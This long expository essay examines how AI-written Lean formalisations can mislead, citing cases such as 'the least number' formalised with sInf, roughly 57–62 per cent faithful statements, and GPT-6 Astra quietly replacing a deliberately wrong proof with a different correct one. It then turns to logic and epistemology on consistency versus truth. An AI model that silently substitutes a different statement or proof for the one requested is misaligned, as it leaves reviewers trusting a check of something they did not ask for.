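The equation always has a solution, $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$, so no $n$ meets the condition, and neither $N$ nor $r$ exists. A faithful translator would have to stop there, but an AI system could translate "the least number" with Mathlib's function `sInf`, which returns the least member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then $N = 0$ and $r = 1$, and the remark becomes $2^2 = 1 + 2 + 1$, which Lean accepts. The proof has no faulty step, but the translation has changed "the least such number" to "the least such number, or 0 if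 there is none".

Translating "the least number" with `Nat.find` instead of `sInf` would have exposed the mistake, because `Nat.find` requires a proof that such a number exists, and nobody could have supplied one here. A reader who knows Lean well would look out for this mistake, but a mathematician who reads `sInf` as an ordinary "least" could easily miss it.

Mistranslated statements are common. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an AI system on 143 problems in theoretical computer science. Lean accepted nearly all the statements the system wrote as well-formed, but only about 57 to 62 per cent had the intended meaning. Lean couldn't detect these errors in meaning.

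Errors can also get through when other AI systems check the meaning. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 verified items, with AI systems doing most of the checks on meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community who looked at one of the books. Meta's researchers claimed that 56 per cent of its target statements had been formalised, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. His finding covers only one of the 26 books, but textbooks should have been a comparatively easy case, because people don't need to be research specialists to understand the original statements.

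### When Lean accepts a different proof

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* describes how the start-up Math, Inc. gave its system only a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, and the system turned it into about 120,000 lines of Lean. The company's systems can also detect and correct minor errors in papers. This helps anyone who wants the theorem, but Lean may then be checking a corrected version of the paper.

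Bastounis and colleagues show how far this can go with the cubic

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1.$$

The theorem is that $p(x) \ge 0$ for every $x \ge -1$. A deliberately wrong proof of it uses the factorisation $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$ and the claim that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is false because it gives $-1$ at $x = 0$, while $p(0)$ is 1. The claim about the factors is false because $x - 1$ is negative whenever $x$ is less than 1. When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead returned a correct proof based on the true factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, in which the squared factor is never negative and $x + 1$ is non-negative for $x \ge -1$.

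Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the written one would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was correct. The same can happen with any AI system that has to keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, because Lean won't accept a faithful translation of a false step. If the written proof is wrong, the system can finish only by proving the theorem a different way.

A system may also depart from a correct proof because another route is easier. Chen and colleagues describe an argument that needs a number at least as large as both of two non-negative numbers, $A$ and $B$. A person would naturally choose the larger of the two, but their system may choose $A + B + 1$, which makes the later inequalities simpler to prove. The same system completed Lean proofs for three of the computer-science problems in OpenAI's October release, and had to reconstruct mathematical arguments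 that were missing from the original manuscripts.

### Four derivatives or five

The team found the same kind of departure in OpenAI's fluid-flow proof. One of its lemmas concerns functions on a torus, which here is a square with opposite edges joined. Let $N$ be the derivative in the fixed direction $(\sqrt2 - 1, 1)$. For a smooth function $F$ with average zero, $N^{-1}F$ is the function, also with average zero, whose derivative in that direction is $F$. The lemma shows that this function exists and limits how large its derivatives can be.

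Write $\|G\|_{C^r}$ for the largest value that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches. The manuscript and the closest Lean theorem then give

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{manuscript:}\quad & \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\\
\text{Lean:}\quad & \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}
\end{aligned}$$

where $C_m$ and $K_m$ don't depend on $F$. To control $m$ derivatives of the answer, the manuscript needs four additional derivatives of $F$ and the Lean version needs five. The Lean bound is weaker because it assumes more about $F$.

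The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break $F$ into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers $k = (k_1, k_2)$. Reversing $N$ can magnify wave $k$ by a factor of about $1 + |k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives can magnify it by a further $(1+|k|)^m$. On the other hand, if $F$ has $r$ bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as $(1+|k|)^{-r}$. The size of each term is therefore at most a constant times

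$$(1+|k|)^{\,m+1-r}.$$

In two dimensions, the sum of these terms is finite if the exponent is below $-2$. The exponent is $-3$ with $r = m + 4$ and $-4$ with $r = m + 5$, so both are enough. The manuscript's count of four looks right, and the mismatch isn't evidence of a mistake in the lemma, but Lean has not checked the lemma as written.

The manuscript and the Lean version also differ in a later bound and in how they prove it. To show that two solutions of the equations must coincide, the manuscript bounds an integral that involves the difference in pressure between them. The Lean version proves a different bound, which also depends on how steeply the difference in velocity varies from place to place. Its proof avoids a theorem that the manuscript cites from the literature. Bastounis and colleagues consider the two bounds hard to compare.

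They also showed both passages to GPT-6 Astra and told it where to look. It described the differences in under four minutes each time. They describe checking such differences by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. If AI systems could reliably find mismatches without that guidance, people could at least concentrate on the passages that differ.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Someone who wants to use the final theorem can rely on the Lean version, provided that it states the theorem correctly. But anyone borrowing the lemma with four derivatives has only the written argument, which needs the same scrutiny as any other paper.

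Translating the Lean proof back into English would give readers an account of an argument that Lean has checked, but the translation could contain mistakes too, so somebody would have to compare it with the code.

### A theorem about every possible text

The team makes a second, much stronger claim, that guaranteeing faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The theorem behind it extends the example of the number $N$ that didn't exist. Take any polynomial $p$ with whole-number coefficients, in the variable $n$ and at least nine others. Is there some $n$ for which

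$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers? If so, "the least such $n$" is a proper definition. If not, it defines nothing, and a faithful translator should refuse it.

No algorithm can answer this question for every polynomial, even with the help of an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. The device could settle any single value of $n$, because a program that searches for a solution halts exactly when there is one. But there are infinitely many values of $n$ to try, and if each has a solution, the algorithm never finishes checking them. Bastounis and colleagues obtain even harder questions, with no upper limit on the difficulty, by using definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there exists".

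This is a worst-case result about a single method that must handle every possible text, so it implies almost nothing about a particular paper. For any single polynomial the answer is yes or no, so either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. The example polynomial takes one line to settle.

The difficulty also comes more from the mathematics than from the translation, since a human translator would face the same question about whether $N$ exists. In a research paper, the author is supposed to prove that the objects they define exist, and a translator can require that proof, as `Nat.find` does. The translator then has to check a proof instead of answering an open-ended question.

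The theorem also assumes that a trustworthy translator must always give either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none is possible. It does not apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues concede that an honest translator would have to leave many cases undecided. Their theorem does rule out a product guaranteed to give the right answer for every text, which is useful to know if a company advertises one. Comparing one lemma in OpenAI's manuscript with its Lean version gives far better evidence about the manuscript than the theorem does.

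### The three objects in the Navier–Stokes claim

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three things that an announcement can conflate: the statement encoded in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement the author advertises. Lean checks only the encoded statement. A person has to check whether that statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, and then whether the theorem amounts to the advertised achievement.

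For the fluid-flow result, Bastounis and colleagues document mismatches between Lean and the manuscript in lemmas and their proofs. Their examples give no reason to think that the final theorem differs. Liu's description of a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one is therefore slightly misleading.

Whether the theorem achieves what OpenAI advertised is more contentious. The announcement's title referred to the Millennium Prize Problem, and the theorem concerns a fluid on which an outside force acts. Liu remarks that it is "not the unforced Millennium Problem". Some readers may take that remark to mean that the result doesn't answer the question for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

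The official description, written by the mathematician Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and the institute offers the prize for a proof of any one of them. Two say that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts, one for fluid filling all of space and the other for flows that repeat periodically. The other two say that solutions can break down in these same settings, meaning that for some smooth initial flow and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts for all time. The official problem therefore allows a force in a proof of breakdown, and Liu's remark is accurate only because it includes the word "unforced".

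In the version for all of space, a forced result qualifies only if the initial flow and the force both die away rapidly at large distances and the force also dies away over time. The proof must also rule out every smooth solution with bounded energy, so exhibiting a single solution that breaks down isn't enough. The part of OpenAI's manuscript about two solutions coinciding appears to serve this purpose. If a smooth solution with bounded energy existed, it would have to match the one that breaks down until the moment of breakdown, so it would break down too.

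If OpenAI's theorem meets these conditions, it answers the official problem. It still doesn't show that a flow can break down without an external force, though many people would assume so on hearing that the problem was solved. A proof without a force, such as the one Buckmaster and Alpöge have claimed, would show that as well. Lean can't determine which of these results the public was promised. A reader can find out only by comparing the formal statement with the official text, condition by condition.

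### Seventeen million lines

Lean proofs have grown quickly. Liu puts OpenAI's proof with an outside force at about 230,000 lines, and Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof without one at about 600,000. In July 2026 the Lean FRO noted a 1.2-million-line proof that Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false. Bastounis and colleagues record that Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's last theorem took 13 million lines. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

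At one line every two seconds for eight hours a day, someone would need more than three years just to look at each line of the Riemann proof once. (The press figure of 250,000 pages is a poor guide to the length. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge apologised for a joke about it.)

The statement is short. Mathlib's version amounts to this, for every complex number $s$:

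$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\} \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12$$

The Riemann hypothesis leaves out the negative even numbers, which are the trivial zeros of the zeta function. The Lean statement also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean assigns every function a value everywhere.

A reader also has to know that $\zeta$ in this statement is the real zeta function and not a stub. Mathlib's definition is technical, but there is a way to test it without following every detail. Mathlib contains proofs that its function equals

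$$1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

whenever the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties. A mathematician who recognises them can be confident in the definition, because the kernel has checked that the function in Mathlib has them.

The age of the statement is also reassuring. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

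Alpöge's code also covers a more general hypothesis. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) points out that this extends only to the Dirichlet L-functions, one family of functions related to the zeta function, and not to all the functions for which mathematicians expect similar results. Anyone who wants to rely on the more general result has to read its statement separately.

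Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has published a running record of his checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* summarises it as of 22 November:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.
- A rebuild on an isolated machine with no network connection produced an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes.
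- Two independently written checkers, nanoda and con-leche, accepted the whole proof.
- Two further runs with the official kernel had not finished, though that kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Head Topics adds that lean4lean, the checker that rejected the fluid-flow proof in the arena, accepted every file of this one, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation. He also tested whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. This helps check the statement as well as the proof, because a misworded hypothesis would probably not imply them. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein repeated the verification and found no errors.

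Mint describes two further precautions that the Lean and Mathlib communities took. Lean is a full programming language, so its source files could in principle contain code that interferes with the check. The communities therefore ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof that can't execute anything. They also used con-leche and another checker, con-ron, both of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. That guarantee is itself a theorem, so somebody has to read its definitions and assumptions.

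All this leaves very little room for error in the steps, and not much in the statement. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding the prize. Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", IBTimes Australia reported in December. The institute had not yet decided whether Alpöge would receive the prize.

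## Why consistency is not truth

The checks on the Riemann proof rely on Lean's axioms being consistent, but consistent axioms can still prove false theorems. More generally, claims are not probably true just because they never contradict one another. For one important kind of theorem, however, consistency is enough.

### A consistent theory with a false axiom

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. A model of the theory is a collection of objects, with relations between them, that makes all the axioms true. Suppose a theory of family relationships has two axioms: everyone has a parent, and nobody is their own parent. A world that contains only Ann and Bob, each of whom is the other's parent, is a model. The axioms are consistent, because no model can make a contradiction true, but this model is not the kind of family they were meant to describe.

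In 1899 David Hilbert wrote to Gottlob Frege that if axioms don't contradict one another, they are true and the things they define exist. Frege thought instead that axioms are consistent because they are true. Kurt Gödel later supported part of Hilbert's view with his completeness theorem, which says that every consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some", has a model, meaning a structure in which the theory is true. *On consistency and existence in mathematics* (Dean, 2020) argues that Frege was also right, in a precise sense, that demonstrating consistency is as difficult as it can be. But the completeness theorem guarantees only that some model exists, and it may not be the one the axioms were meant to describe.

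The best-known example concerns Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and proof by induction. Logicians give every possible proof a code number, which turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. The claim that PA is consistent then becomes

$$\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA}): \quad \text{no number codes a proof of } 0 = 1 \text{ from the axioms of PA.}$$

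Let $T$ be PA with the *opposite* of this claim as an extra axiom. If PA is consistent, so is $T$:

1. If $T$ led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$, because PA's axioms would rule out its opposite.
2. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that PA can't prove $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ if PA is consistent.
3. So $T$ doesn't lead to a contradiction.

The extra axiom is still false, since PA is consistent by assumption. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gives this as an example of a consistent theory that proves a false sentence. For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, he adds that the same construction works with Robinson's Q, a much weaker theory without induction.

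Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, admits that it sounds very weird for a model of arithmetic to contain a proof that arithmetic is inconsistent. It is less weird once we see what this "proof" is. PA can prove, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it doesn't code a proof of $0 = 1$, because checking a single number is a finite calculation. $T$ contains all these denials along with the claim that some number does code such a proof. This doesn't produce a contradiction, because any one derivation can use only finitely many of the denials. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, shows that the number coding the "proof" in a model of $T$ is always *non-standard*, meaning that it comes after all the ordinary numbers. It doesn't correspond to any proof that a person or a computer could write down.

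$T$ gives wrong answers to concrete questions. A program that searches for a proof of $0 = 1$ from PA, and stops if it finds one, will run forever if PA is consistent, but $T$ proves that it halts. A stronger property, 1-consistency, rules this out. Roughly, a 1-consistent theory never proves that a search will succeed when it won't.

A claim that a search will *never* succeed is safer. Suppose a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic proves Fermat's last theorem. If the theorem were false, some particular numbers would satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$, and a calculation in the theory would prove this. The theory would then prove both the theorem and a counterexample, which would make it inconsistent. So the theorem must be true even if some of the theory's axioms are false. The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of the same form, so consistent axioms would be enough there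 too. Consistency gives no such guarantee for a claim that something exists, but people can check an explicit example, such as Alpöge's polynomial map, without relying on doubtful axioms.

Testing new claims for consistency with old ones can also favour false claims. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2016) makes this point with theories like $T$. The claim that $T$ is consistent is true, but adding it to $T$ produces a contradiction. This is because $T$ implies that PA contains a proof of $0 = 1$, and any proof in PA is also a proof in $T$, so $T$ implies that $T$ is inconsistent. Adding the false claim that $T$ is inconsistent produces no contradiction, so someone who began with $T$ and accepted only what was consistent with it would accept this claim and reject the true one.

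### Whether a theory can prove its own consistency

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to Lean's axioms as well as to PA, since it covers any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can recognise. No such theory can prove the standard formula for its own consistency, though this is less of a problem for checking than it sounds.

Even a proof of that formula would do little to reassure a doubter, because an inconsistent theory would prove it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns what can be derived within one formal system, and that mathematicians may still have a conclusive argument from outside it. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent by using a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. PA can't prove that this form of induction is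 valid, so anyone who relies on Gentzen's proof has to accept that induction on other grounds.

A program can still check whether a particular proof follows the rules. But confidence in the rules has to come from somewhere else, such as an understanding of what the axioms mean, long experience without a contradiction, or a consistency proof in another theory.

The meaning of a consistency claim also depends on how "proof" is defined. J. Barkley Rosser proposed a definition in which a proof of a claim counts only if no proof of the opposite has a smaller code number. Under this definition, PA can prove that $0 = 1$ has no proof. PA has a proof of $0 \ne 1$, so any proof of $0 = 1$ with a larger code doesn't count, and only finitely many smaller codes need to be checked. The theorem is genuine, but it would mislead a reader who assumed that "proof" had its usual meaning.

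Sergei Artemov of the City University of New York rejects the usual reading of Gödel's theorem. In Artemov (2024), *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, he treats the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) as an infinite series of claims, each stating that a particular derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. He gives a procedure that constructs a PA proof of each claim, and he proves within PA that the procedure always works. He calls this a *selector proof*. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that PA can prove its own consistency in Hilbert's original sense, although Gödel's theorem about $\mathrm{Con}(\mathrm{PA})$ remains correct.

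A bare selector proof is easy to construct, as Grobner shows with a two-part procedure. If a derivation doesn't end in $0 = 1$, the procedure turns the calculation that confirms this into a formal proof. If it does, the procedure extends the derivation to prove the false claim that it doesn't, since everything follows from a contradiction. The procedure therefore always produces the required proof, even for an inconsistent theory.

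Artemov and Grobner agree that a real consistency proof also needs an argument for why no derivation can end in a contradiction. One of Artemov's examples is a theory built in layers, starting with PA, where each later layer adds the axiom that the layer below is consistent. Every derivation is finite, so it belongs to some layer, and the axiom added in the next layer implies that the derivation doesn't end in a contradiction. But the same argument could be made, word for word, if the bottom layer were inconsistent, and the added axioms it uses would then be false.

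Artemov replies to this kind of worry that the mathematical argument has to stand on its own, and that formalising it only shows which assumptions it needs. That is a sensible use of formalisation, but he goes too far in claiming that trust in a theory's consistency then reduces to verifying one finite certificate. Someone who doubts the axioms will also doubt a certificate that depends on them. Grobner is more moderate, and regards selector proofs as stronger than checking individual derivations but weaker than proving the single statement that Gödel's theorem concerns.

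### Four statements about a whale

In computing, an *ontology* is a formal list of kinds of things and the relations between them. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the list and looks for contradictions. Suppose that someone enters these statements in order:

1. Every whale is a fish.
2. Every whale is a mammal.
3. No mammal is a fish.
4. Luna is a whale.

The reasoner reports no error for statement 1 because nothing else on the list conflicts with it, and statement 2 causes no conflict either. Once statement 3 is added, nothing can be both a mammal and a fish. Any whale would have to be both, so the class of whales must be empty. A reasoner can flag this as suspicious, but the list is still consistent because all three statements are true of a world without whales. Adding Luna, a whale, makes the list inconsistent.

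The contradiction proves that at least one of the four statements is false, but not which one. Removing any one of them makes the rest consistent:

| Statement removed | What follows from the other three |
|---|---|
| 1 | Luna is a mammal and not a fish |
| 2 | Luna is a fish and not a mammal |
| 3 | Luna is both a mammal and a fish |
| 4 | There are no whales |

A zoologist would remove statement 1 because they know it is false, which the logic alone doesn't show. The other three repairs keep it. Counting how many repairs keep each statement doesn't help, since each is kept in three of the four. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a procedure for choosing among conflicting claims that also starts by finding the largest sets of claims that are consistent with each other. It then selects the most plausible set, which requires information about the claims beyond whether they conflict.

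The right repair can even depend on what the words mean. People once used "fish" for any animal that lives in the sea. In that sense statement 1 is true and statement 3 is the mistake.

A reasoner can find a contradiction in an ontology only if the ontology rules something out. A list that contains only statements that every member of one class belongs to another, or that certain individuals belong to certain classes, can never be inconsistent. All its statements are true of a world with a single object that belongs to every class and bears every individual's name. Such a list could contain thousands of errors and still pass a consistency check. Adding statements like "no mammal is a fish" makes the check stricter, provided those statements are correct.

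### Coherence as a theory of truth

Two claims can contradict each other even when each is consistent with everything people believe about a subject. "Jane Austen wrote exactly ten sentences on 17 November 1807" is consistent with everything people believe about her, and so is the same claim with "eleven". Consistency with other claims is therefore not enough to make a claim true. Some philosophers have held that a claim is true if and only if it fits with a specified set of other claims, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, some early versions of this view took "fits with" to mean "is consistent with". Most people assume instead that a claim about whales, for example, is true because of what whales are like.

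Later versions require a closer connection. A true claim has to follow from the specified set, or the claims have to support and explain one another. Bertrand Russell's objection, which he published in 1907, applies to these versions too. In outline, it has three premises:

1. A claim is true if it coheres with some coherent set of claims.
2. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one such set, and "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another.
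3. These two claims can't both be true.

The premises contradict one another. Since it is easy to invent a coherent story in which Austen is hanged, and nobody can be hanged for murder and also die in bed, premise 1 must be false. (Russell's own example was a bishop, and The Philosophers' Magazine notes that his argument is known as the "Bishop Stubbs objection".)

Defenders of the theory agree that premise 1 is false, but say they never held it. They think a true claim has to cohere with what people actually believe, or would believe at the end of inquiry, and nobody believes the story about the hanging. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, doubt that any of the philosophers usually called coherence theorists held what is now called the coherence theory.

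Ralph Walker argued in 1989 that this reply raises the same problem again. Invented stories can include claims about what people believe, so something has to make it true that people believe one set rather than another. If a plain fact makes it true, at least one truth depends on a fact and not on coherence. James Young answers that a coherence theorist can accept that people really hold certain beliefs, because the theory requires only that the *truth* of the claim "people hold these beliefs" consist in its coherence with those beliefs.

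Even if Young is right, the theory is little help to someone checking an argument. In 1870 the claim that Mars had no moon fitted well with what astronomers believed. If truth is coherence with current beliefs, the claim was true then and became false in 1877, when Hall saw the moons. If truth is coherence with the beliefs people would hold at the end of inquiry, the claim was false all along, but nobody in 1870 could have compared it with those beliefs.

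Brand Blanshard defended the coherence theory of truth by appealing to how we check claims. He argued that we test them by their coherence with our other beliefs. If truth were correspondence with facts, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match them, so coherence wouldn't be a test of truth. He concluded that truth must be coherence. Rescher objected that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A good test can sometimes give the wrong result, just as a medical test can miss a disease without anyone concluding that the disease consists of a positive test.

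### When agreement is evidence

In a 1985 book, Laurence BonJour used coherence to explain when a belief is *justified*, not what makes it true. The reason for a belief is usually another belief, which needs its own reason, and this could go on forever. BonJour answered that what needs justifying is a whole system of beliefs, and that coherence justifies it. Consistency was only one of his requirements for coherence. A system is also more coherent if its beliefs support one another through many inferences, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained.

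Incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, so most coherence theories give a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes. BonJour gave this role to "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which simply strike a person, as when someone looks up and finds that they believe it is raining. He and C. I. Lewis both compared beliefs to witnesses, but they differed on whether agreement among such beliefs can justify them if none deserves any trust by itself. BonJour thought it could, while Lewis, who had written about the problem in 1946, thought each belief needed at least a little credibility to begin with.

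A small calculation shows what agreement among witnesses can do. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, and that a witness reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one report the probability is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

If a second witness of the same kind independently reports the claim, it becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8^2}{0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.2^2} = 0.64.$$

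Two unreliable witnesses have made an unlikely claim more likely than not, because they would both report it by mistake only 4 per cent of the time. A third report would raise the claim's probability to 0.88.

The calculation multiplies the witnesses' probabilities, which is valid only if their reports are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report tells us nothing more about what the other witness will say. If the second witness copies the first, their agreement was certain in advance, and the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.31. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise judges independently, it rises only to 0.40. The two reports may be worded identically in all these cases, so someone who compares only the reports can't tell how strongly their agreement supports the claim.

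Now suppose each witness tosses a coin and reports the claim if it lands heads. The probability of a report is 0.5 whether or not the claim is true, so one report leaves the probability at 0.1. A hundred agreeing reports also leave it at 0.1. Erik Olsson, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry on coherentism, proved a general version of this in 2002. The following three conditions can't all hold:

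- The reports are conditionally independent.
- Neither report, taken alone, changes the probability of the claim.
- The two reports together raise it.

BonJour's position requires all three. If the first two hold, the third is false, so on this reading Lewis was right.

BonJour's view is still tempting, partly because the witnesses in his examples are more credible than they seem. Suppose there are 100 equally likely suspects. Each witness has only a 10 per cent chance of knowing who did it and telling the truth, and otherwise names a suspect at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he is guilty rises from 0.01 to 0.11. If two independently name him, it rises to 0.60, and if three do, to 0.95. Each witness looks almost worthless, but a single report makes John's guilt about eleven times more likely. If that 10 per cent chance were zero, the probability would stay at 0.01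 however many witnesses named him.

Michael Huemer, who published an early proof against BonJour in 1997, now thinks it relied on the wrong definitions of independence and lack of credibility. Under his new definitions, agreement can add support even if the reports have no credibility individually, though he hasn't shown that it must. Poston (2021) also argues in *Coherence & Confirmation* that theorems of this kind have limited consequences for what people should believe. However, the standard definition of independence has proved useful in many other fields, and giving it up to save BonJour's claim would sacrifice a lot.

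### Whether more coherence makes truth more likely

Perhaps coherence can still rank sets of claims that have some credibility, so that the more coherent set is more likely to be true. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that it can't. The encyclopedia entry illustrates their reasoning with a simpler example than theirs. Jane says that Tweety is a bird, and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly, because most birds fly. Then Rick says that Tweety is a penguin, which explains the other two claims and makes the set more coherent. Klein and Warfield's argument is that

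1. adding an explanation can make a set of claims more coherent,
2. adding new information makes it less likely that the whole set is true, and
3. so a more coherent set can be less likely to be true.

Luc Bovens and Olsson pointed out in 2002 that adding a third claim to a set also adds a third report, which is evidence. This counts against premise 2, which seems undeniable because three claims can't all be true more often than two of them are. Suppose Tweety is chosen at random from 1,000 animals: 480 birds that fly, 10 penguins, 10 other birds that can't fly, 400 flightless animals that aren't birds, and 100 flying animals that aren't birds. Each speaker is like the witnesses above, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

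Klein and Warfield are right that, before anyone speaks, the chance that Tweety is a flightless bird is 2 per cent and the chance that Tweety is a penguin is 1 per cent. After Jane and Carl have spoken, the chance that both their claims are true is about 8 per cent. After Rick has spoken too, the chance that all three claims are true is about 14 per cent. The argument fails because premise 2 is false once we take the reports into account.

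Their conclusion was right, but for a different reason. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is at least as likely to be true, even if the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. They found two sets of three claims where the witnesses' reliability determines which set is more likely to be true. In this example, each set has a 0.1 chance of being entirely true. In set A, exactly one claim is false with probability 0.2, and all three are false with probability 0.7. In set B, exactly two are false with probability 0.9. Each claim has its own witness, who reports it with probability 0.8 if it is true. The table gives the chance that all three claims are true after all three witnesses have reported them.

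| Chance that a witness reports a false claim | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Set B is safer to trust if the witnesses are good. Two or three false claims are then very unlikely, so the main danger is a single false claim, which can occur only in set A. If the witnesses are poor, there is a substantial chance that two claims are false. That is a much bigger danger for set B, so set A is safer.

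A measure of coherence depends only on the claims, which are the same in both rows of the table, so it must rank the sets the same way in each row. One popular measure divides the chance that all the claims are true by the chance that at least one is. It scores set A at 0.33 and set B at 0.1, so it ranks the wrong set higher when the witnesses are good. A measure that ranked set B higher would be wrong when the witnesses are poor. In 2005 Olsson proved a similar theorem using just two witnesses who report the same claim.

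These theorems show that a more coherent set of claims is not guaranteed to be more probable, but they don't rule out a useful tendency. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases, for almost all the established measures of coherence. This supports the ordinary practice of taking a coherent story more seriously, as long as one has some reason to think the sources are independent and at least slightly reliable.

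### What a contradiction proves

If two witnesses contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, whether or not they are independent and however reliable each has been. Olsson, who is sceptical about what coherence can prove, accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs.

The same imbalance appears in computation. Deriving a contradiction from a set of axioms proves that the set is inconsistent, and a program that works through every possible derivation will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. But no program can confirm the consistency of every consistent set of axioms. If one could, running it alongside the first program would decide whether any given set of first-order axioms is consistent, and a theorem Alonzo Church proved in 1936 rules that out.

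Church's own work shows that an inconsistency can stay hidden for years. In a July 1932 letter to Gödel, he suggested that the incompleteness theorems wouldn't apply to a system of logic he had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent. One derivation was enough, even though nobody had found a contradiction for years, because failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Similarly, if Edward Nelson's argument that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent had been correct, it would have outweighed all earlier experience of using arithmetic without trouble.

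Passing a consistency test is still some evidence that a set of claims is true, and the evidence is stronger the more often false sets would fail. Suppose a set has a 0.50 chance of being entirely true. Passing the test raises that chance to only 0.51 if 95 per cent of false sets would also pass, but to 0.95 if only 5 per cent would.

AI models' answers may agree because they share a mistake, so passing a consistency test does not show that the answers are true. The same problem arises in surveying. If a surveyor measures all three angles of a flat triangle, most mistakes will stop the angles from adding up to 180 degrees. If the surveyor measures only two angles and calculates the third from them, the total will be 180 degrees however bad the measurements are. Someone who sees only the final figures may not be able to tell which method was used.

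## What consistency tests on AI models can and cannot show

When nobody knows the right answers to the questions put to an AI model, researchers can ask several related questions whose answers have to fit together, and look for answers that don't. Suppose a model gives a 30 per cent chance that a train will arrive more than an hour late, and a 20 per cent chance that it will arrive more than ten minutes late. Every train that is more than an hour late is also more than ten minutes late, so at least one of these figures is wrong. We know this before the train arrives, although we can't tell which one.

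### Chess, forecasts and bail

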